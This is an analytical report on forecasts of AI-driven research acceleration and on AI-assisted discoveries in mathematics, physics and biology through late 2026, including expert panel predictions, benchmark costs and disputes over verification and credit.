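They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume both tripled each year, which gives a return of ln(3)/ln(3), or 1. They measure capability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) and estimate that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. The product of the return to research, this 6.5-point gain and the fractional increase in research effort per extra ECI point exceeds 1 if that increase is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

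To see how close AI companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies hadn't established that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that it makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

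Small changes to the inputs can reverse this result. Cunningham and colleagues mention Ho's estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises 10x a year. Changing only that input lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they observe. With a twofold productivity gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the observed figure is only about 4%. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam estimates that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, which puts the threshold much further away.

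The pace of progress doesn't show whether a system has crossed the threshold either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the same loop, finds that a system can cross it before anyone sees an acceleration, and that a system can progress rapidly without crossing it. So the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic could occur on either side of the threshold.

Even a real acceleration might be brief. If AI helps with only some parts of training a model, the other parts eventually hold progress back. Some gains also have a limit. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI agents to robots that help pick apples. According to the accounts they cite, agents have so far made only the easy improvements, which correspond to the lowest apples.

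For other sciences, the kind of progress matters as much as its speed. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in "narrow" capabilities, such as improving an algorithm's score, than in the broad capabilities most of the economy needs. They can imagine AI solving old problems in mathematics and finding new materials through computational chemistry while messier fields advance slowly. A narrow system might also make broad progress easier, for instance by discovering an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples.

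### Which fields come first

We can use these models to infer the likely order in which fields will benefit, but not the dates. Mathematics and software should benefit first, because most of the work is thinking and coding, and a computer can check many of the results. In these fields, cheaper inference leads quite directly to more small discoveries. Major discoveries depend more on better AI models, since extra copies of the same model tend to repeat each other's work.

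Laboratory sciences should follow mathematics, at different speeds. Fields with good simulations or plenty of unexamined data should follow sooner because, as in mathematics, researchers can do more of the work on a computer. For example, a chemist who can rule out most candidates in simulation needs far fewer bench tests. Where every idea needs its own slow experiment, cheaper AI work makes little difference until models become good at choosing experiments.

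Clinical results should come last. Suppose, for illustration, a new drug takes two years to discover and eight to test in patients and get approved. Eliminating the discovery stage would speed up the whole process by only 1.25x. Manufacturing adds more work, and *Where We Are Headed* argues that AI will speed up the steps from a verified discovery to a mass-produced product but not automate them.

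The time needed to confirm a discovery affects when OpenAI's forecast of more significant discoveries from 2028 can be tested. A proof announced that year could count as a major discovery within months, once mathematicians had checked it and seen what it made possible. If an AI system designed an important drug in 2028 and testing took eight years, the drug's importance would not be confirmed until 2036.

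## What experts and forecasters predict

Human forecasters can allow for slow experiments, regulation and the possibility that an approach stops working, all of which trend lines leave out. But on the few questions resolved so far, experts have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. It also asks the same questions of the public and of superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) counts people as superforecasters if they ranked in the top 2% in a year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament or did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open.

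For the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel answered questions between 20 November and 20 December 2025. One question asked them to predict the best score any AI would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

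The miss is less dramatic in absolute terms. A commenter on the post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. When the panel made its forecasts, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. But the Forecasting Research Institute had already reported, in a September 2025 paper, that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

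Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast METR's 80% time horizon. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). For the end of 2026, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

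Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling time of about seven months. That matches METR's trend since 2019 rather than the faster trend since 2024, so the median expert seems to have relied on the longer record.

For an 80% horizon of eight hours, the median dates were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. At four months per doubling, the horizon would go from Mythos Preview's level to eight hours by about the end of October 2026. The experts' two medians also fit together oddly. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 means a doubling time of more than two years, so the typical expert expected progress to slow sharply. (The two medians needn't come from the same person.)

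### Forecasts of actual discoveries

LEAP has also asked about discovery directly, and its *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The first three rows below are probabilities, and the rest are shares of sales or papers.

| Question | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
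| AI solves, or substantially assists in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% |
| The same by 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| The same by 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of recently approved US drugs, 2030 | 5% | 2.2% to 10% |
| The same in 2040 | 25% | 10% to 50% |
| Share of materials science papers that are "AI-engaged", 2030 | 30% | 15% to 60% |

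The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions in mathematics for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Almost anyone would consider solving one a major discovery. AI's contribution counted as substantial assistance only if people probably could not have produced it without AI. Experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

Mathematicians solved one of the seven problems in the first 25 years. If solutions keep arriving at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more within t years is 1 − e^(−t/25). Counting from the survey, that gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The median expert's forecasts of 10% and 20% nearly match the first two figures. So the median forecast to 2030 barely exceeds the historical pace, though it also assumes that AI will take part in whatever gets solved. A rate estimated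 from one event is very uncertain, but the comparison shows that the median expert gave little weight to the trend in AI's mathematical ability.

Panelists with high forecasts emphasized that trend, pointing to AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad and to computers' ability to check proofs. Those with low forecasts replied that an Olympiad problem can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career and may need new concepts. One said it is not obvious where to find enough problems for reinforcement learning that are beyond the level of human experts but have solutions that can be scored.

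The optimists also relied on a forecast by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In January 2025, he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Panelists later identified it as the one about the Navier–Stokes equations. That period ended in July 2026, and OpenAI has since claimed a result about the same equations. Hassabis knew more about DeepMind's work than any panelist could, but his company benefits when people expect it to succeed. A forecaster with a low estimate quoted the Clay Institute's president, who was not selling AI and said in June 2025 that it was "very far away" from producing anything serious on the problems.

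That assessment may already be out of date. Zvi reports in *AI #196* (thezvi, 26 November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the seven problems. They wrote the proof in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. If mathematicians accept the proof, an event that the median expert gave a 10% chance of happening by 2027 happened about 14 months after the survey.

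One such surprise doesn't refute a 10% forecast, since about one in ten events given that probability should happen, but it does help compare forecasters. The most optimistic tenth of experts gave a probability of 44.5% or more for 2027, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 3% or less, so the result favors the optimists over the pessimists by about 15 to 1 or more.

It is less clear how LEAP should score the question. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding a prize, and some panelists gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 because of this rule. Anyone who took the question to require the prize itself would consider even a correct proof in November 2026 too late for 2027.

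Drugs take much longer. Superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of recent drugs' sales in 2040, compared with 25% for experts and 15% for the public. This is one of the few questions on which superforecasters expected clearly more from AI than experts did. For 2027, the median expert expected a share of only 1.6%. One panelist made a strong case for a low forecast that year, noting that the path to approval typically takes over ten years and that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have entered the final phase of trials. Sales are also an odd measure of discovery, because a single blockbuster could push the share up while a dozen good treatments for rare diseases would hardly change it.

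The question about papers uses abstracts to measure how many researchers use AI, which is little guide to what they find. A question about AI's weaknesses in 2030 is more relevant. The median expert expected half the panel to regard a limited ability to generalize as a serious limitation of the best systems then, and 55% to say the same of limited metacognition, which includes knowing what one doesn't know. Researchers need both abilities to work on unanswered questions, which helps explain why so many panelists expected few major discoveries before 2030.

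### Automated coders and researchers

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when AI will take over AI research. Its forecasts use three milestones:

| Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Daniel Kokotajlo: median of mid-2028 (April 2026). Brendan Halstead: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 (August 2026) |
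| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, according to all the forecasters (November 2026) |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 (November 2026) |

The second milestone covers only AI research. The third comes closest to scientific discovery, because a system that reached it would match the best scientists in every part of their work that doesn't require manual tasks or a laboratory.

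Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had been late 2029 until the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. In August the group added a new method that doesn't need time horizons. It estimates AI's uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* are a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20x for an automated coder:

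time to automated coder = 5 months × log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months

This gives a date of May 2028, but the present uplift is hard to measure. An uplift of 4x, the average in an Anthropic staff survey, would move the date to September 2027, while 1.2x, the top of the range METR found in a study of developers, would move it to May 2029. The 20x requirement is also a judgment, although the forecasters consider it less uncertain than the required time horizon.

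Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, using uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave him basically the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three. The group concedes that it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views, though it tried not to look at the results before choosing.

Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in response to METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI is already speeding up research as much as the *AI 2027* scenario projected for five months from now. In August, they had graded progress at only 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Eli Lifland's median for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about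 2030 to 2027.

The median moved by three years in three months, which suggests that the earlier estimate was quite uncertain. The new median depends heavily on one investigation of one company. The low end of METR's range, a 1.3x speed-up, is also close to what some well-informed people had expected. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15x to 1.3x for this year.

Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam is much more skeptical because the group's forecasts draw on benchmark results that he thinks have little to do with real research tasks.

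### Why the forecasts are so far apart

LEAP's panel gives much later dates for general AI. In its survey of April and May 2026, LEAP defined general AI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor, which would be $600 an hour at the $120 an hour used earlier for an engineer.

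Experts gave a median year of 2050 for general AI and superforecasters gave 2047, both assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists. The median expert put the chance of that agreement at 80%. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of general AI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The chance therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, later than the usually quoted 2050.

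The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, which could easily prove false. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive has called for a global voluntary slowdown and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. Forecasters can also use conditional questions to find out what evidence would change people's minds. For METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how fast AI would progress given various hypothetical test results.

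The AI Futures Project gives top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, while the median LEAP expert's forecast implies about a 20% chance of general AI by 2039. Definitions don't explain this gap, since top-expert-dominating AI is in most respects harder to achieve than LEAP's general AI. Some of the difference may come from timing, because LEAP's panel answered six months before METR's report. Most of it probably reflects disagreement about whether to extend recent trends or to assume that AI will progress more like earlier technologies. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

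Forecasts made by very different methods have moved earlier. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the expected wait for two versions of general AI had shrunk from about 50 years to about five as of 2025. Between surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Leaders of the main AI laboratories expected general AI within one to four years. They see unreleased models first, but predicting early dates also helps them raise money and recruit staff.

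These forecasts are about general AI, not scientific discovery. A system that proves theorems but can't do an accountant's job wouldn't meet LEAP's definition, but it might still transform mathematics. The Millennium Prize question is therefore more useful for judging OpenAI's 2028 claim, even though it covers only one field and sets a very high bar.

### Can AI predict scientific advances?

If people struggle to date discoveries, AI might do better. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested this with a benchmark called CUSP. They collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, mostly in biology, AI and medicine, and turned them into four kinds of task:

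- Say whether a stated advance will happen by a given date. Some of the statements are altered versions that did not come true.
- Choose which of four technical approaches will achieve it.
- Propose a method for achieving it.
- Predict the month in which it will become public.

The results below cover only advances made after each model's knowledge cutoff, when its training data end. Random guessing would score 50% on the first task and 25% on the second.

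| Model | Yes or no | Choice of approach | Median date error | Dates within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 79% | 6.5 months late | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 70% | 13 months late | 36% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48% | 59% | 10 months late | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 53% | 26 months late | 26% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 47% | 12 months late | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 | 45% | 43% | 4 months late | 75% |

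The models were good at recognizing how an advance might work, but they predicted whether it would happen no better than chance. When asked to propose a method, even GPT-5.4 scored only 5 out of 10, and its proposals rarely resembled the method that succeeded. A better grasp of the science didn't lead to more accurate dates, since Llama 3.3 predicted dates best despite being the worst at choosing the approach.

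Every model tended to predict dates that were too late. GPT-5.4, for example, predicted November 2029 for a finding about opioid receptors that researchers published in December 2025. Some of this is due to the test's design, because CUSP's date questions cover only advances that had happened by March 2026, about seven months after GPT-5.4's cutoff. A sensible forecaster who expected some of these advances in 2026 and others in 2029 would look too late on average, because the test leaves out similar advances that haven't happened yet.

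The same problem affects a question whose answer nobody knew when the models made their predictions. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, and the models had to predict when it would pass 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 83% the next month, earlier than any of them had predicted. Questions that resolve quickly are graded first, so early results will tend to make forecasters, including the human panels, look as if they underestimate the pace of progress.

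Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same background material on 100 advances in AI. The people got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and their dates were more accurate. However, they answered after many of the advances had happened and may have partly remembered some, despite instructions to skip any they recognized. GPT-4o is also an old model. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 search for material from before its cutoff, its timing score on advances after that cutoff rose by only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, so missing background knowledge explained only a small part of its poor timing.

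For now, the date an AI model predicts for a discovery deserves little weight. The model could be quite useful to a human forecaster for listing ways the discovery might happen, but the forecaster would still have to judge which of them will work and when.

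## What AI systems have discovered so far, against the forecast for 2026

In November 2025 OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. By early December 2026, AI systems had far exceeded that forecast in mathematics, producing computer-checked solutions to two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their results in physics and biology were much weaker.

Such results are easier to compare if we ask the same five questions about each: what was new, who chose the problem, how much people contributed, who checked the answer, and what it cost.

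### Where AI stood in late 2025

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, has language models rewrite computer programs and keeps the versions that score best. It found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 needs. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring program, and anyone could check the answer.

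Two weeks after making its forecast, OpenAI published a paper on early science experiments with GPT-5. The paper included four new mathematical results, all modest, which the human authors had checked.

Other claims from that period failed. A physics journal peer-reviewed and published an article based on an idea from GPT-5, and the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim then concluded that the article was wrong. Peer review alone is therefore not a reliable check on this kind of work. The mathematician Peter Woit discusses the case in his blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop*.

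### The first results of 2026

In January 2026 the Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger brought OpenAI a problem about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. He chose one that his collaborators could state clearly but had failed to solve. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing them up.

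Strominger said the findings would interest "the cognoscenti in some sub-field of theoretical physics", which is close to this report's definition of a small discovery. Alex Lupsasca, a co-author who works at OpenAI, called the result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. Strominger was less sure what the AI had added, since his group might have found the trick the next day or never.

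In March, GPT-5.4 Pro became the first model to solve a problem from Epoch AI's collection of open mathematical problems. Epoch AI had rated the problem "Moderately Interesting". Two people outside Epoch AI, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got the solution from the model. *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could then solve the problem at least some of the time.

The First Proof challenge in February showed that a plausible proof can be wrong. OpenAI published its attempts at all ten problems and said at least five were probably correct, but experts rejected one that it had been confident about (Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*). The mathematicians who set the problems had already solved them privately, so even the correct answers were not discoveries.

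### Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of mathematical problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists 1,217 of them on his website, and 652 were still open in September 2026. Some are famous, but others had few readers until he publicized them there. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom says that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques.

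Google DeepMind ran a proof-searching system on all 353 Erdős statements that contributors had by then translated into the proof-checking language Lean, and it settled nine. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the nine statements belong to only seven problems, and that the system unambiguously resolved four of those problems. For the others, it proved one part or a variant, or the wording needed interpretation. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) instead describes the nine statements as nine unsolved problems, two of them open for 56 years.

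OpenAI announced a much more important result on 20 May. Its model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had written many papers on this famous problem. Quanta Magazine reports that within days, people used related techniques to solve other important problems. Of all the AI results of 2026, this one has the best evidence of influence on later work.

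On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results from its Astra model, each with a proof in Lean. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that Lean can't verify that the formal statement matches the original problem or that the result matters, and that none of the ten had been peer reviewed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that the publicly available Claude Fable reproduced about half of them within a day, with a generic prompt and no internet access (eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*). He works for a competitor, and his test needs an independent comparison.

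### A test that counts the failures

Company announcements usually leave out how many problems a model failed to solve. Epoch AI and Bloom therefore chose 68 open Erdős conjectures before running any model. Bloom picked difficult, interesting conjectures whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

Five models each got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access or human help, and had to write their proofs in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four solved none.

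The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247. If one counts only those, a solution appears to cost about $230. But the other 66 attempts also cost money:

66 × $300 + $218 + $247 = $20,265

That is about $10,000 per solution, or 44 times the average cost of a successful attempt. An announcement that gave only the cost of successful attempts would understate the cost of the research by a factor of 44.

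The run actually cost more than this. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI calculated the cost using the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Each failed attempt cost $545 to $572, which puts the whole run at about $37,000. The larger budget also let Astra disprove a third conjecture for $405, but the official score excludes that result because it cost more than $300. Counting all three solutions, the cost per solution is about $12,000, so the pricing mistake hardly changes it.

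Neither figure includes the cost of the four models that solved nothing. If those models spent their full budgets, they would have added about $82,000, bringing the total to roughly $51,000 for each of the two official solutions. A mathematician who already knows that Astra is the best model can avoid this expense. The figures also leave out the time people spent choosing and formalizing the problems.

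Epoch AI then tried again with larger budgets and different setups. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved five conjectures across all its attempts, at a cost of more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solved conjecture. Some of that money was spent solving the same conjectures again. Astra solved the two from the official run every time it tried, ten attempts in total, but succeeded only once in three tries at two of the others.

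The table applies a slow and a fast price decline to two of these costs:

| What the cost covers | Cost per solution in 2026 | After two years at 5x a year | After two years at 13x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official run, counting failures up to $300 | $10,000 | $400 | $59 |
| All of Astra's attempts | $44,000 | $1,760 | $260 |

Two solutions are too few to estimate the cost of a solution precisely. With 2 successes in 68 attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate on similar problems runs from about 0.4% to 10%, so it could cost from about $3,000 to more than $80,000 to solve one. That uncertainty is about as large as the difference between a 5x and a 13x decline over three years.

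The other 63 conjectures had no price to extrapolate, because Astra never solved them.

Yet by 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, up from the five that Astra had solved by 1 September. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, attributes many of the new solutions to a mass release of proofs by OpenAI. Even if prices fall 13-fold a year, they drop by only about a third in two months, so better models, more spending or both are much more likely to explain the jump than cheaper inference.

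The problem that Astra solved over budget is historically the most interesting. Erdős posed it in 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total, such as the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that for suitable n the fraction can be as small as one likes. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom found a more natural way to express it using lattices.

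### Navier–Stokes and the mass release

The Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem is whether a fluid flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) presents a proof that the equations can break down when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Proving this version is one of the ways to solve the problem under the official prize statement.

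An unreleased model found the proof, but people directed its work. After hearing a rumor that others had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI's researchers set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. About 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution and passed useful ideas between the groups.

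OpenAI counted 130 billion output tokens for Navier–Stokes and about 300 billion across all the problems it tried. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that OpenAI researchers estimated the cost at "millions of dollars". At an assumed $10 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens would cost $3 million, which is consistent with that estimate. After two years, the same work would cost $120,000 if prices fell by a factor of 5 each year, or about $18,000 if they fell by a factor of 13.

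The proof passed Lean's check, but the paper is 166 pages long, and the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News in September that he didn't think any person had completely verified it. Lean makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but mathematicians still need to read the proof to learn from it.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many have Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warns of possible errors in the rest. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. A single referee judging one manuscript a week would need about 14 years to finish.

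The solutions to Bloom's hard problems show that at least some of the 722 manuscripts are important. But these solutions are a tiny part of the release, and the total number of manuscripts is a poor guide to how many will interest specialists. Woit calls the release a "slopocalypse" in his post *AI and Chiral Fermions*.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. By August 2026, Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve it. Anthropic reported that Claude failed but found a smaller result about the Riemann zeta function in the attempt. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and an internal version of Claude had found a proof of the hypothesis.

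Alpöge chose the problem and, by his own account, steered Claude towards a promising approach over months of work. He also wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he had limited mastery of some of the mathematics. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes one of Claude's contributions, which was to choose the length of a chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts.

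The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A day after its release, the organization that develops Lean and the one that supports its main mathematical library certified both the proof and the formal statement of the hypothesis. *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mint, 2026) reports that they used several independent proof checkers, including two that have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that mathematicians have since compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines and found it correct.

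This is about as strong as a correctness check can be, but it covers only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a broader statement that many results in number theory assume. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says the certificate doesn't extend to it.

The proof arrived much earlier than expected. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had expected the hypothesis to remain unproven until 2035. In October, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that people and AI together might prove it by 2050.

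### Physics

Quantum gravity is the unfinished attempt to combine quantum mechanics with Einstein's general relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of spacetime. Standard calculations that combine them produce infinities. On 25 November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works at OpenAI, posted a preprint proposing a way around the problem. He had worked with GPT-6 Astra for months and used about 400 million tokens, which would cost $4,000 at $10 per million. OpenAI provided the computing.

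Chandrasekaran starts with a region of spacetime bounded by the light leaving one event and the light arriving at another. He solves Einstein's equations on this boundary, then turns only the remaining variables into quantum ones. He says this gives a finite answer for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. He also recovers the standard formula for black hole entropy and, at low energy, Einstein's equations.

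Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) describes how an OpenAI researcher uses GPT-6 Astra to propose a theory of quantum gravity. The researcher chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while the AI agents calculate, explore alternatives and review arguments.

The preprint describes only empty space, one of its important steps is heuristic, and it predicts nothing that anyone can measure today. It acknowledges these limits, which Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* lists. *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), a Russian news report, raises a more serious objection. In general relativity the laws of physics don't depend on the choice of coordinates. The preprint takes this symmetry as an axiom but doesn't prove that there is a consistent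 theory satisfying all its axioms. If there is none, the finite answers don't describe a theory.

Oppenheim wrote that the work doesn't come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems. He supports a rival theory, so his judgment calls for some caution. Woit called the work a publicity stunt. Another physicist, Nirmalya Kajuri, noted that it contains calculations that would once have taken years (Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*). Oppenheim and Kajuri can both be right, since a long calculation may be correct and still fail to answer the main question.

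A physical theory must also agree with experiment, which Lean can't check. A consistent theory can describe a universe that is not ours (Science 2.0, *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, 2026). Several theories of quantum gravity already exist, but physicists lack an experiment to choose between them. For now, Chandrasekaran's preprint is a proposal and doesn't count as even a small discovery.

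A less famous preprint may turn out better. Physicists often do calculations by replacing spacetime with a grid, but for fifty years they have had trouble doing this for the weak force, which treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI for a year, proposed extending a method from 1998. He refined the idea over several rounds with Astra and outside experts, and Astra led the final proof. Woit hadn't followed the details, but he thought the problem was important and saw much more human work in the preprint than in OpenAI's mass release. As far as Woit knew, Craig had never written about this area. If the proof holds up, it will be a good example of AI helping an expert work outside his specialty.

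### Biology

Anthropic announced on 23 September that its new molecular biology laboratory had made its first discovery. In the laboratory, Claude agents read papers and propose hypotheses, which human scientists then test. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports that 950 agents searching DNA data took 21 hours to find a repeating pattern around a known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had described this pattern before and compared it to the one that led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

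Biologists objected to the comparison. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. CRISPR became important because scientists worked out what it did and learned to control it. The new system may never become a useful tool, but narrowing millions of sequences to one promising candidate is still helpful.

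A research group in Copenhagen disputes that the pattern was new. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the group says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, researchers already knew of the pattern but hadn't published it. That wouldn't prove that the agents got it from the group's conversations, and only Anthropic has the records that could settle the question.

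OpenAI's work on neurodegenerative disease is at an earlier stage. In a passage Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, OpenAI says that thousands of agents examined data on how disrupting individual genes affects cells in the mouse brain, and each proposed explanations for one disruption. The agents reproduced earlier human findings and suggested new leads, which still need to be tested in experiments. OpenAI's team estimated that people would need months to a year for the same analysis. Smith calls the work a possible breakthrough treatment, which is more than OpenAI claims in that passage, but he also describes recent results of this kind as minor and preliminary.

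### Who made the discovery

Some of these disputes are over which people deserve credit. Before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had solved the forced version of the question for fluids without viscosity. OpenAI acknowledges that they solved it first. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

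The Copenhagen group's complaint raises the same difficulty. Scientists who discuss unpublished work with a chatbot may influence a later model without anyone being able to prove it. Companies could reduce the doubt by letting independent auditors search their training data and logs when someone disputes a discovery.

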